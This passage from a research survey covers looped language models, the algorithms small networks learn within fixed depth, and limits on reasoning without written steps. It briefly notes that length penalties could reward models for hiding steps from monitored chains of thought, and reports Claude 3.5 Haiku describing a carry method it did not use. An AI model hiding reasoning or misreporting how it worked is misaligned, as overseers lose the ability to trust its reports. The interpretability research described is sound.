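On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage, always running three loops does nearly as well as the adaptive methods. On the other two benchmarks, the number of loops could not be reduced for all questions at once under the same rule, so the savings came from stopping early on some questions and running longer on others. This is decent evidence that adaptation helps on those two benchmarks.

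An untrained rule, which compares the answer probabilities after successive loops, saved 23.8% of the loops on average, about the same as the probe, so the result doesn't show that the model needs to learn when to stop. Pagadala also tried the probe on two benchmarks that he had not used in development, and it exceeded the one-point limit on one of them, Social IQa, which tests social reasoning. There it stopped after two loops on 1,785 of 1,930 questions and lost 3.26 points of accuracy. The gate lost no accuracy on Social IQa, but it saved only 2.8% of the loops.

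These tests used multiple-choice questions, with one stopping decision for each. Writing text requires a decision for every token, and many tokens may be easy. Pagadala cites a study by Olszowiec and colleagues (2026) of eight looped models. In most of them, the large majority of tokens already had their final top prediction after the first loop.

An answer can also settle while its scores are still changing. If the leading answer's score rises sharply between two loops, a rule that waits for small changes will continue, even though the change has only widened the lead. Luo and Yu (2026), in *Prediction Dynamics in Depth-Recurrent Language Models*, measured this effect on completed runs of Huginn and Ouro, where the later scores were already known. They could tell that the remaining loops wouldn't change the answer earlier when they used both the direction and size of each score's changes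 than when they used size alone. The difference was 22% to 34% of the full depth, or about 7 to 10 of Huginn's 32 loops. A real stopping rule doesn't have the later scores, so it could capture only part of this. The main comparison also had just 32 questions per benchmark.

### From fewer loops to less time

Counting skipped loops can overstate how much computation is saved in practice. Pagadala notes that Ouro's released code runs all four loops for every token and uses the gate only to choose which loop's result to read, so it saves no computation. He estimated his own savings from the stored results of full four-loop runs.

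Skipping loops in practice is difficult because processors handle many texts at once. A standard batch gives every token the same sequence of operations, so a token that stops after two loops must either wait for the others or leave the batch. Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis built a system that removes finished tokens between loops and fills their places with new ones (*Depth-Adaptive Inference of Looped Language Models via Continuous Depth Batching*, 2026). At the thresholds they selected, Ouro generated 1.32 to 1.53 times as many tokens per second as it did when every token went through four loops. This is 96% to 99% of the maximum speedup they estimated for the model's stopping behaviour.

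Huginn's speedup was 1.30 to 1.37. Half of its distinct layers are outside the loop and run once for every token, regardless of when the loop stops. Early stopping also doesn't reduce the time a model spends reading the prompt, which was up to 36% of the total.

The experiment replayed prerecorded stopping decisions, so it shows that a system can save time by running fewer loops, but not that the model stopped on the right tokens. Running three of Ouro's loops for every token would give a speedup of up to 4/3 with no special scheduling. By Zhu and colleagues' figures, that would lower the smaller model's MMLU score by about 0.7 points.

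Skipping can also damage a model whose training didn't include it. Yu and colleagues added an Ouro-style gate to a looped Mamba model. When a token skipped its later loops, Mamba's hidden state for those loops wasn't updated, and the model's predictions on later tokens became much worse. After more training with real skips, the model ran about half the loops and predicted text almost as well as with all of them.

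### A price on written tokens

A model that writes a chain of thought can already vary its computing time, since each token is another forward pass and the model determines when to end its reasoning. Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers charges nothing for these passes. Developers can add a price:

reward = (1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0) − α × number of tokens.

If α is 0.00005, another 2,000 tokens of checking add a penalty of 0.1, so they are worth writing only if they raise the chance of a correct answer by more than 10 percentage points. The trade-off is the same as in Graves's method, except that the unit of time is a whole forward pass whose output people can read.

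A fixed penalty per token mainly discourages work on hard problems, which need the longest solutions. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, instead rewarded or penalised each attempt according to its length relative to other attempts at the same problem (*Kimi k1.5*, 2025). Among correct attempts, the length term ranges from +0.5 for the shortest to −0.5 for the longest. If the attempts take 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 tokens and are all correct, they get +0.5, 0 and −0.5. A wrong attempt can be penalised for being long but gets no bonus for being short. Developers multiply the term by a chosen weight and add it to the reward for correctness.

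The company found that the penalty could slow learning at the start, so it phased the penalty in. It also trained a short-reasoning version, using the penalty and a much lower maximum length. That version solved 60.8% of the AIME 2024 problems with an average of 3,272 tokens, while the long-reasoning version solved 77.5%. Because the maximum length changed as well, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty.

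If training penalises a model for each token it writes but not for the computation inside each forward pass, it rewards the model for leaving a step out of its text whenever it can do that step within a forward pass. This could make the model's reasoning harder to monitor.

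## What algorithms do trained networks find within a fixed depth?

To learn which algorithm a trained network uses, researchers compare its internal vectors with the intermediate results that a candidate algorithm would produce. In the best cases, they also change those vectors and check that the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Most of this work uses small networks and tasks for which researchers can write down the candidate algorithms in advance. Unlike the networks with halting gates in the last section, these networks had no penalty on computation time during training.

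### Shortcuts for step-by-step machines

Suppose a lift in a nine-storey building moves up or down one floor with each instruction, except that "up" has no effect at the top and "down" has none at the bottom. The task is to give the lift's floor after every instruction. The obvious algorithm updates the floor one instruction at a time, so a network that made one update per layer would need 100 layers for 100 instructions.

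In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) study machines like this, which have a fixed set of states and a rule for moving between them. They call a solution a shortcut if its depth grows more slowly than the number of instructions, and consider only shortcuts whose width grows at most polynomially.

They prove that every such machine has a shortcut of logarithmic depth. The network treats each instruction as a table that gives the next floor for every current floor. Combining the tables for two "up" instructions gives a single table that sends floor 1 to 3, floor 7 to 9, and floors 8 and 9 both to 9. The network can therefore combine neighbouring instructions in a tree, as with permutations, without first computing the lift's position.

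Some machines have shortcuts whose depth doesn't depend on the number of instructions. Krohn and Rhodes proved in 1965 that any machine can be broken into simpler ones. If the machine contains no group as complicated as the permutations of five cups, these parts are cyclic counters and memory cells that keep the last value written to them. One transformer layer can simulate a counter by averaging over the whole input, or a memory cell by attending to a single position, so the number of layers depends only on the number of states. For machines that do contain such a group, a constant-depth shortcut would mean that TC0 equals NC1.

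A network needs only two layers to track which floor the lift is on. The first layer adds up all the moves so far, counting "up" as +1 and "down" as −1. This total can differ from the actual floor, because moving up at the top or down at the bottom has no effect. The second layer therefore finds the last time the lift was at the top or bottom and counts only the moves since then.

Liu and colleagues looked for this algorithm in a trained four-layer network. One head in the first layer spread its attention evenly over the input, as adding up the moves requires. Some heads in the fourth layer attended to the latest visits to the top or bottom floor. Attention patterns alone don't prove that the network computes the floor this way, and Liu and colleagues don't claim that the learned algorithms match the ones in their proofs.

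They also trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 machines, using random sequences of 100 instructions. The table shows the fewest layers at which the best of 20 training runs reached at least 99% accuracy.

| Machine | States | Fewest layers |
|---|---|---|
| Lift with nine floors | 9 | 2 |
| Turning and flipping a square | 8 | 3 |
| Turning and flipping a triangle | 6 | 5 |
| Even permutations of five cups | 60 | 7 |
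| Even permutations of four cups | 12 | 10 |
| All permutations of four cups | 24 | 13 |
| All permutations of five cups | 120 | 13 |

All of these networks must use some shortcut, since they have far fewer than 100 layers. But the order of the rows doesn't fully match the theory. The even permutations of four cups have a constant-depth shortcut and those of five cups probably don't, yet networks needed more layers for the four-cup machine. Liu and colleagues suggest that the larger group may be easier to learn because its labels carry more information.

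Training was also unreliable. For a machine made of three independent switches, the best accuracy was 100% with ten layers and 80.6% with sixteen. The table therefore shows the depths at which training succeeded, which may be greater than the depth the algorithm needs.

### Where the shortcuts fail

A simple shortcut for parity is to count the 1s and then check whether the count is odd. The step-by-step algorithm stores only "odd" or "even", but the shortcut needs the full count, which for a string of 100 bits can be anything from 0 to 100. In random strings of this length, the count is nearly always between 35 and 65, so a network that memorises which counts are odd sees few training examples outside that range.

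As this explanation predicts, accuracy fell when Liu and colleagues tested the networks on strings with unusually many or few 1s. It also dropped sharply on strings longer than those in training. An LSTM, a type of recurrent network, stayed perfectly accurate in both tests. So did a transformer whose attention was biased towards recent tokens and which wrote out each state before computing the next.

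The slower algorithm was therefore more reliable, but the shallow networks had too few layers to run it in a single pass. Training instead found a substitute that fitted the training data.

### Two ways to track the cups

The shallow networks in those experiments could have combined the permutations in several ways. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, tried to find out which method language models use. They trained or fine-tuned GPT-2 and Pythia models on sequences of 100 permutations of three or five cups. The models had to give the running product after each permutation.

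Their main test compares two runs on sequences that differ only in the first permutation. At a chosen layer of the second run, the researchers overwrite the vectors at the first t positions with those from the first run, then check whether the model gives the first run's answer. The value of t at which this works shows how far information about the first permutation has travelled by that layer. Each candidate algorithm predicts a different pattern:

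| Algorithm | How far the information travels |
|---|---|
| Chain | One more position per layer |
| Tree | Twice as far with each layer |
| Constant depth | All the way after a few layers |

The researchers found the tree's doubling pattern using probes trained to read the running product from a layer's vectors. The length of the sequences on which the probes worked grew roughly exponentially from layer to layer. In some models, the strongest attention links also formed an untidy, tree-like pattern.

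Other models combined the tree with a partial constant-depth method. Their early layers computed whether the whole sequence amounted to an even or odd number of swaps, which rules out half of the possible answers. The tree then determined which of the remaining answers was correct. Some attention heads in these models attended mostly to odd permutations. On a measure of this behaviour, the top head in a three-cup model scored 90%, compared with 3% in a model that used the tree alone.

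Models that differed only in the order of their training data could learn different mechanisms. Model size had little effect on which mechanism a model learned, but earlier training had a large effect. Pretrained Pythia models usually learned the tree alone, while those trained from scratch tended to work out parity first. Training a pretrained Pythia model on parity before the main task consistently switched it to the parity method. Models that used only the tree tended to learn faster and perform better on longer sequences.

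A much shallower algorithm exists for three cups. Any rearrangement of three cups is a rotation, possibly followed by a swap, and each swap reverses the direction of all later rotations. A network can therefore compute at every position whether the number of earlier swaps is odd, use that to give each rotation a plus or minus sign, add up the signed rotations, and take the remainder after dividing by three. This takes a constant number of layers, whereas the tree needs seven rounds for 100 permutations.

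Li, Guo and Andreas ran most of their tests on a 12-layer model, which should be deep enough for both algorithms, but they found no model that used the constant-depth algorithm for the whole task. If training strongly favoured fast algorithms, we would expect to see that preference here. The result isn't decisive, because counting to 100 and taking a remainder may be hard for a network to learn.

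The six positions of the triangle in Liu and colleagues' table correspond exactly to the six arrangements of three cups, and a five-layer network tracked 100 moves almost perfectly. Five layers are too few for a tree that combines two results at a time, so the network must have combined more than two at once or used some form of counting. It seems that networks found a faster method when they had few layers and used a slower one when they had more than they needed. The experiments being compared differ in their inputs and training, so this is only suggestive, but the hard limit on depth would produce the same pattern even if training had no preference for speed.

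### Adding on a clock face

In modular addition, numbers wrap round as they do on a clock, so 8 + 6 = 2 modulo 12. The obvious method is to add the numbers and then subtract 12 if the result is 12 or more. Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113 and found that it used trigonometry instead (*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, 2023).

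For 8 + 6 modulo 12, the algorithm works like this:

1. Place each number on a circle, 30° apart. The number 8 is at 240°, with coordinates (cos, sin) = (−0.5, −0.87), and 6 is at 180°, with coordinates (−1, 0).
2. Find the coordinates of the summed angle with the identities cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y. These give (0.5, 0.87), the point at 60°, where the number 2 is.
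3. Give every possible answer c the score cos(60° − 30° × c). The number 2 scores 1, while 1 and 3 score 0.87.
4. Repeat the calculation with the numbers spaced 150° apart, and add the scores. Now 2 scores 1 again, but 1 and 3 score −0.87. The totals are 2 for the right answer, 0 for its neighbours and at most 1 for any other number.

The network used five of the 56 possible spacings modulo 113. The formula in step 3, summed over those five, accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's output scores.

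The researchers also replaced 433 of the 512 neurons in the feed-forward layer with trigonometric formulas, which raised the loss by only 3%. When they removed the ten directions that carry the sines and cosines, the network did worse than it would have by giving every answer the same probability. This is some of the strongest evidence for any learned algorithm, because the researchers changed the computation as well as observing it.

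The network first memorised its training examples. It learned the trigonometric algorithm over thousands of further passes through the data, then lost the memorised answers. Nanda and colleagues attribute the change to weight decay, a penalty on large weights, since the trigonometric solution needs smaller weights than memorisation. Both solutions run through the same single layer, so the change did not make the forward pass faster.

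*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) found that small changes to the network can produce a different algorithm, which averages the two points instead of adding their angles. The midpoint between 8 and 6 lies at 210°, and the midpoint between 0 and 2 lies at 30°, on the same line through the centre. Every pair that adds up to 2 has its midpoint on that line, so the line gives the answer. This fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle, such as 1 and 7, because their midpoint is the centre. Networks make up for this by using several circles with different spacings.

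To tell the algorithms apart, Zhong and colleagues isolated one circle at a time in a network with fixed attention weights. The midpoint formula explained 99% of the variation in the network's output scores, compared with 75% for Nanda and colleagues' formula. A standard transformer learned Nanda and colleagues' algorithm, which adds angles. Zhong and colleagues explain that adding angles requires multiplying two inputs, which attention can do, whereas the midpoint method needs only absolute values, which the feed-forward network can easily compute.

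*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that a single abstract algorithm underlies these different solutions. Both methods fit in one layer, and which one a network learns seems to depend on which operations its architecture makes easy. Recurrent networks also learn to represent the numbers with a few sines and cosines, according to *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025), so the representation isn't unique to transformers.

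### Rough and exact addition in a language model

The school method for addition works from right to left because each column may need a carry from the one before. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, and found two parallel paths. One estimates the sum, and the other works out its last digit exactly, using the fact that 6 + 9 ends in 5. If the estimate places the sum between 88 and 97, for example, the answer must be 95, the only number in that range ending in 5.

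When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method, including the carry. This explanation was evidently based on how people describe addition, not on the model's own computation.

The researchers traced the paths by replacing parts of the model with a substitute that is easier to interpret. The substitute only approximates the original, so the tracing may have missed other paths. The tracing is weaker evidence than the nearly complete account of the modular addition network.

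Adding two-digit numbers with a carry takes only a few dependent steps, which almost certainly fit within a large model's depth, so the hard limit doesn't explain why the model uses parallel paths. A preference for speed could explain it, but so could the way training works. A rough estimate of the sum and a correct last digit each improve the model's predictions on their own, so training can improve each path separately. The carry method is less useful until all its steps work together.

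### Fitting a formula to examples in the prompt

Language models can learn from examples in their prompt without any change to their weights. Researchers study this ability with linear regression. The prompt contains pairs of a vector x and a number y, where y is a weighted sum of the entries of x. The network must work out the hidden coefficients of that sum from the examples and predict y for a new x.

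A standard method for linear regression is gradient descent, which starts with a guess and repeatedly changes it a little in the direction that reduces the error. Several earlier papers proposed that transformers do something similar, with each layer performing one step. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) argues that trained transformers use a much faster method.

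Their comparison is with iterative Newton, a method for inverting the matrix that summarises the examples. For a single number s, it improves a guess m for 1/s with the rule

new m = 2m − s × m².

If the error is 1 − s × m, each step squares it. With s = 4 and a starting value of m = 0.1, the errors are 0.6, 0.36, 0.13, 0.017 and 0.0003. Methods like this are called second-order because they use the curvature of the error surface as well as its slope.

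The difference between gradient descent and Newton's method matters most when the examples vary far more in some directions than in others. The condition number is the ratio of the largest variation to the smallest. When it is 100, gradient descent with a safe step size removes only about 1% of the slowest part of the error per step, so it needs 459 steps to reduce that part to 1% of its starting value. Newton's method also starts slowly, but it squares the error at each step. If its error in the slowest direction starts at 0.9999, it falls below 0.01 after 16 steps.

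Fu and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer on problems with 20 unknown weights and up to 40 examples. With a condition number of 100, the figures were:

| Method | Steps |
|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 2,000 to converge |
| Iterative Newton | 21 to match the transformer |
| Trained transformer | 12 layers |

They also trained a new output stage for each layer, to see what the network would predict if it stopped there. On examples that vary equally in all directions, each layer from the third to the ninth advanced the predictions about as much as three more Newton iterations. The number of gradient descent steps needed to match the predictions grew exponentially with the layer, and some single layers made as much progress as hundreds of steps.

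Fu and colleagues prove that a transformer can run k iterations of Newton's method in k + 8 layers. Their construction would need 29 layers for 21 iterations, so the trained network is either more efficient or doing something else. They claim only that it approximates some second-order method, because BFGS, another fast method, matches the layers in a similar way. They also acknowledge later work by Vladymyrov and colleagues (2024), who found a variant of gradient descent that converges just as quickly. The evidence comes from comparing predictions, which can rule out slow algorithms but can't identify the one the network uses.

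Ordinary gradient descent wasn't a realistic option for this network because, at one step per layer, 12 layers fall far short of 2,000 steps. The result is good evidence that training can find a fast algorithm when the task requires one, but it doesn't show that training would favour a fast algorithm over a slower one that also fits within the network's depth.

### Searching graphs and chess positions

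A step-by-step search for a path through a graph starts at one point, visits its neighbours, then visits theirs, and so on. Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, trained small transformers to find paths and extracted the steps of their computation. The networks instead searched from every point at once. They kept a set of the points reachable from each point, and each layer combined these sets, so the length of the paths covered could grow exponentially with the number of layers. This closely resembles the path-doubling algorithm that Merrill and Sabharwal used in their proof.

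The networks learned this only with carefully chosen training data, and they had more trouble as the graphs got larger. Neither adding parameters nor letting the networks write out their search steps solved the problem. The difficulty seems to be in learning the algorithm. The depth limit doesn't obviously explain these failures, since path-doubling needs only one more round when the longest path doubles in length.

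Chess programs usually look ahead by trying out moves and replies one after another. Leela Chess Zero also has a neural network that can suggest a move in a single pass, without this explicit search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner et al., 2024) found signs that the network still looks ahead within that pass. Changing its vectors at the squares involved in a later move had an unusually large effect on its choice of the current one. A probe could also predict the best move two turns ahead from these vectors with 92% accuracy.

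This is reasonable evidence for short look-ahead because the experiments included changing the network's internal vectors. But the researchers selected positions in which the network found a single best line of play, so the result doesn't show that the network compares many branches as a search program would.

### Telling a limit from a preference

To separate the hard limit from a soft preference, researchers would have to keep the task fixed and vary the number of layers. The eight permutations of five cups from the start would be a good choice, with their seven-step chain and three-round tree. Suppose that each multiplication takes one layer, and that the networks differ only in depth. The two explanations then predict:

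| Layers in the network | Hard limit only | Hard limit and preference for speed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Tree | Tree |
| 8 | Chain or tree | Tree |
| 32 | Chain or tree, possibly spread over many layers | Tree, finished in the early layers |

Accuracy wouldn't distinguish the explanations, because both algorithms give the right answer. The researchers would need tests like those of Li and colleagues to identify the algorithm and the layer where its answer is ready.

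Finding the tree in the deep networks still wouldn't settle whether training favours fast algorithms, because the tree may just be easier to find. A further test would start with weights that already implement the chain and continue training on the same task. If the networks switched to the tree, researchers could check whether the tree also had smaller weights, which weight decay would favour regardless of speed. They could also repeat the test on tasks where the slower algorithm is simpler.

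Existing experiments cover only parts of this design. Nanda and colleagues found broadly the same trigonometric algorithm in networks with different numbers of layers, but that algorithm needs so little depth that the result doesn't test a choice between fast and slow algorithms. Fu and colleagues found the same rapid convergence in a 24-layer transformer as in the 12-layer one, but 24 layers are still far too few for 2,000 steps of gradient descent. Merrill and Sabharwal varied depth in their permutation experiments, but measured only accuracy.

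A few results suggest that networks don't finish early even when they can. Two layers were enough for Liu and colleagues' networks to track the lift, but their four-layer network still had heads in its last layer that detected the top and bottom floors. The 2026 experiment on synthetic data described earlier gave more direct evidence that transformers spread a computation over their spare layers.

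## How much can language models work out without writing their steps?

A language model may answer a question correctly when it writes out its reasoning but get it wrong when it has to answer at once. One possible reason is that the question needs a longer chain of dependent steps than a forward pass allows. Another is that the model has enough layers but never learned to do the steps internally. Or the model may store all the relevant facts, but have one of them only in layers that have already run by the time it is needed. Only the first reason involves the hard limit on dependent steps, since different weights in the same network could prevent the other two failures.

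### The ceiling of a task

The circuit results described earlier count one wrong answer as failure, so they don't tell us how often a model would be right without a chain of thought. He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, define a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that any shallow circuit can reach on it. For inputs of length n drawn from a given distribution,

ceiling = the highest probability of a correct answer, among circuits of depth at most d and size at most n^s.

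The circuits can use majority gates and random bits. The numbers d and s must stay fixed as n grows, because otherwise a large enough lookup table would always raise the ceiling to 100%.

He and colleagues use the ceiling to define three degrees of seriality:

| Task | Ceiling | Degree |
|---|---|---|
| Add numbers modulo 60 | 100% | Not serial |
| Multiply even permutations of five cups, when nearly every list has at most three that move any cups | Close to 100% | Inherently serial: no shallow circuit is right on every input |
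| Multiply random permutations of five cups | 1/60, twice the guessing rate | Average-case serial: every shallow circuit fails on at least a fixed share of long inputs |
| Multiply random even permutations of five cups | 1/60, the guessing rate | Maximally serial: no shallow circuit does noticeably better than guessing on long inputs |

In the second task, a circuit can pick out the three permutations that matter and multiply only those. In the third, it can count the permutations that take an odd number of swaps, which rules out half of the 120 possible answers.

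The last three rows depend on a slightly stronger version of the conjecture that TC0 and NC1 differ. That conjecture implies only that shallow circuits fail on some lists, so He and colleagues also have to show that random lists are just as hard. Suppose that a shallow circuit did slightly better than guessing on random lists of even permutations. To multiply a particular list a, b, c, we can choose random even permutations r, s, t and u, and give the circuit the list

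r⁻¹as, s⁻¹bt, t⁻¹cu,

where r⁻¹ is the permutation that undoes r. The inner permutations cancel, so the product is r⁻¹(abc)u, and removing r⁻¹ and u gives abc. The disguised list is completely random, so the circuit has its small advantage on it. By running many disguised copies side by side and comparing the answers statistically, a slightly larger shallow circuit could find abc almost every time. It could do this for any list, which contradicts the conjecture.

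He and colleagues prove three theorems about chains of thought, all based on the fact that running a transformer a constant number of times is still a shallow computation.

The first, which they call Necessity, is that a model's accuracy can't exceed the ceiling if its finished chain is replaced with text that doesn't depend on the chain, such as filler or a copy of the question.

The second, Depth, is that no shallow computation can closely imitate the chains of a model that beats the ceiling. If a model is 90% accurate on a task with a ceiling of 20%, the distribution of imitated chains must differ from the distribution of real ones by at least 0.7, on a scale where 0 means they are identical and 1 means they don't overlap.

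The third, Locality, is that the model needs only one more pass to produce its answer once the chain is finished. A shallow circuit can therefore compute the answer from the question and the chain at least as accurately as the model does.

These theorems hold however developers train the model. But they are asymptotic, and a network with 64 layers may be deep enough for every problem in a real benchmark. They also set only an upper limit on accuracy without written steps, and a model can do much worse than it.

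### Small networks without a chain

He and colleagues trained transformers with two, four or eight layers on lists of 8 to 128 group elements. Four-layer networks that wrote the running product after each element were 100% accurate on the even permutations of five cups at every length. When the researchers replaced these products with filler, random tokens or a template, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, close to the 1.7% expected from guessing.

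Other networks wrote no chain, but their training supplied the correct running product at every position. The researchers measured how far into the list these networks were still at least 90% accurate at every position:

| Layers | Permutations tracked |
|---|---|
| 2 | About 8 |
| 4 | About 30 |
| 8 | About 110 |

This is good evidence of a depth limit. Longer lists didn't increase the number of permutations that a two- or four-layer network could track, but doubling the layers roughly quadrupled it. The networks must combine several permutations per layer, since one multiplication per layer would let them track only a handful. They also tracked more than Merrill and Sabharwal's fitted formula predicts, which is about 31 permutations for eight layers, though that formula is for 95% accuracy and comes from training on lists of up to 1,024.

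A lack of layers doesn't explain every failure. In one experiment, four-layer networks wrote only every k-th running product. When they wrote every second one, each step had to combine the last written product with two more permutations. Four layers should be enough for that, because networks of the same depth tracked about 30 permutations without writing any intermediate products. But accuracy stayed at the guessing rate unless the networks wrote every product.

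He and colleagues conclude that a chain helps only if its length grows with the input. That can't explain this result, because a chain with one step for every two list elements also grows with the input. It seems more likely that training failed to find the method without a correct answer for each multiplication. This would also explain why networks trained only on final answers did no better than guessing even at adding eight numbers modulo 60, which networks could do without a chain when training supplied the running totals.

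The results are harder to interpret for a group of 60 elements that combines the even permutations of four cups with a counter modulo five. Its ceiling is 100%, but four-layer networks without a chain got only 25% of the products right at length 128. They had learned the part of the answer that depends on counting and guessed among the four possibilities that remained. He and colleagues say that training didn't find the shallow circuit for the rest. But four layers may also be too few for that circuit, since Liu and colleagues' networks needed ten layers to track the same permutations of four cups.

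### Open models without a chain

He and colleagues then gave the five-cup problem to Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The prompt described it as an object going through a series of rotations and listed the effect of every rotation on every orientation. With a chain of up to 2,048 tokens, Qwen3-32B found the final orientation 62% of the time after four rotations and 29% after eight. When filler replaced the chain, no model scored above 3% at any length.

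Following four rotations takes only four lookups in the prompt, and Qwen3-32B has 64 layers, so depth is unlikely to be the problem. The models' accuracy also fell to about the guessing rate on the two groups with a ceiling of 100%, where He and colleagues had expected almost no loss. On a task of counting marked items, which a shallow circuit can do, filler lowered Qwen3-32B's accuracy by 2 percentage points on the shortest texts and 80 on the longest. A large drop after erasing the chain therefore doesn't show that a task needs serial computation, because the model may have learned to do the task only in writing.

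This matters for the paper's results on mathematics. He and colleagues tested Qwen3-32B and three DeepSeek reasoning models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. After each model finished its reasoning, they replaced that text with filler and forced the model to answer immediately.

| Benchmark | Models | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems | All four | 52 to 60 points |
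| AIME 2025 | Qwen3-32B | 69 points |
| AIME 2024 | Qwen3-32B | 82 points |

The models still solved 13% to 33% of MATH-500, with the largest model doing best. He and colleagues interpret these as the problems that the models can solve without serial computation. But nobody knows the most that a model could solve this way on either benchmark, and some of the problems that the models missed may also have shallow solutions. The gains from filler that Greenblatt found with Claude Opus 4.5 are therefore consistent with the theorems, since a model below that limit can still improve.

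Keeping only part of the chain of thought shows more clearly when the model reaches its answer. Given the first 25%, 50% or 75% of its reasoning on AIME 2024, Qwen3-32B answered 13%, 33% or 60% of the problems correctly. The kept text already contained the correct answer 16%, 38% and 68% of the time, so the model could seldom finish the remaining work without writing out the steps.

Shuffling the sentences of the chain changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points, presumably because the sentence that states the answer survives. Shuffling all the tokens hurt accuracy about as much as erasing them. He and colleagues explain that putting the tokens back in order would take serial work. But they also prove that two models with identical chains can respond to shuffling in opposite ways, so a drop in accuracy after shuffling may reflect only how the model reads damaged text.

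### Accuracy and the number of steps

If depth limits what models can do without a chain of thought, their direct answers should get worse as problems require more steps. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (Kurtulush, 2026) tested this on Llama-3.1-8B and two Qwen-2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Each model answered questions either directly, with a limit of 32 tokens on most benchmarks, or after a chain of thought of up to 2,048 tokens.

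The chain raised accuracy by 54 to 68 percentage points on two maths benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH. On MMLU and ARC-Challenge, which mostly test knowledge, it added no more than 4.6 points. Qwen-32B's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, varied with the number of calculations in the reference solution:

| Calculations | Direct answer | With a chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.2% | 97.9% |
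| 2–3 | 53.8% | 94.8% |
| 4–6 | 18.0% | 91.5% |
| 7 or more | 7.1% | 92.9% |

The last row covers only 14 problems, but the same model's direct answers on MATH also got worse as problems contained more equations. On a version of GSM8K with new names and numbers, writing out the steps raised the three models' accuracy by 60 to 65 points, compared with 54 to 68 on the original, so memorised answers don't explain the gain.

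The direct answers weren't strictly a test of a single forward pass, though. A limit of 32 tokens allows 32 passes, or 2,048 layers in sequence for Qwen-32B, and is enough for a model to write "12 × 3 = 36, 36 − 8 = 28". The limit was 64 tokens for MATH and 256 for HumanEval, a coding benchmark. Kurtulush acknowledges that the limits don't enforce a single pass, but argues that they are too short for extended working. That argument is reasonable for long solutions but less convincing for short ones.

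More steps also give a model more chances to make a mistake. A model that got each step right 80% of the time would solve 80% of one-step problems and 21% of seven-step problems, however many layers it had. The decline in the table could therefore come from unreliable arithmetic as well as a lack of depth.

Kurtulush also assigned each benchmark to a circuit class, with GSM8K and MATH as P-complete and MMLU and ARC as TC0. These labels are informal, because P-completeness describes how a problem behaves as its inputs grow without limit, and GSM8K problems take only about two to eight steps. When another language model classified individual questions by type of computation, it agreed with Kurtulush on 96% of GSM8K questions but only 1.5% of ARC questions. Overall agreement beyond chance was 0.293 on a scale where 1 is perfect, far below the target of 0.7 that Kurtulush set before the study.

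Kurtulush reports a correlation of 0.66 between a benchmark's depth and how much a chain of thought helps. But the calculation uses only two depth values, one for maths and coding and the other for MMLU and ARC. It shows that chains of thought help more with maths and coding, which differ from MMLU and ARC in many ways besides depth.

### Questions that combine facts

Factual questions provide a simpler test because researchers can check separately whether the model knows each fact. In one example from *CaKE* (2025), the model must complete "The capital of the country that Eddie Mathews was a citizen of is". It must recall that Mathews was a citizen of the United States, and then that the country's capital is Washington, D.C. Researchers call each fact a hop.

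In 2024, several groups found that language models often fail such questions even when they can recall each fact separately. *Hopping Too Late*, a paper by Biran and colleagues, describes one possible cause. By the time the model has identified the United States, the layers that could supply its capital may already have run.

In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) studied how much training the task takes. They invented 500 people linked by 20 relations, such as "teacher" and "instructor", and trained the smallest GPT-2 model, which has 12 layers, on all the individual facts. They also trained it on some of the possible questions, such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?", and tested it on new ones, which it had to answer without writing any steps. The table shows the training sets with which it succeeded.

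| Hops | Training questions | Share of all possible questions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20,000 | 50% |
| 3 | 200,000 | 25% |
| 4 | 2 million | 12.5% |

With half as many questions, accuracy was only 4.9% for three hops and 6.3% for four. The network had 12 layers in every case, so those failures came from training rather than depth. The network needed much less data to learn four-hop questions when each of the first two hops had only one possible relation, which suggests that the number of combinations makes the task hard to learn. Larger GPT-2 models, with up to 770 million parameters, also needed more data for questions with more hops.

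Training the model on two-hop questions first, then three-hop ones, cut the number of four-hop questions it needed from 2 million to 100,000. Mixing the easier questions in with the four-hop ones helped much less.

Yao and colleagues also prove that the number of layers must grow in proportion to the number of hops in the worst case, if the network's attention doesn't depend on which person the question is about. Their bound is

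layers ≥ hops / (8 × bits per number × width × attention heads).

For the smallest GPT-2 with 16-bit numbers, this comes to one layer per 1.2 million hops, so the bound doesn't explain why the network struggled with four hops.

*How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes another network that learned late. The prompts contained the two facts along with irrelevant ones. A three-layer transformer guessed at random for much of its training, then suddenly reached 100% accuracy without gaining any layers.

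### Facts in the wrong layers

A network can also learn to combine facts in general but fail with particular ones. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-layer transformer on a large set of invented facts, but used only some of them in two-hop training questions. The network learned to answer new two-hop questions if the second fact had appeared in those training questions. If it had seen the second fact only in isolation, accuracy stayed near chance, even though it could recall that fact when asked directly.

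The network usually identified the intermediate entity, such as the United States in the earlier example, by layer 5. It then had to look up the second fact in the layers above. But when training presents a fact on its own, the lower layers do the lookup and the upper layers only turn the result into an output token, so the upper layers never learn the fact in a form they can use for a second hop.

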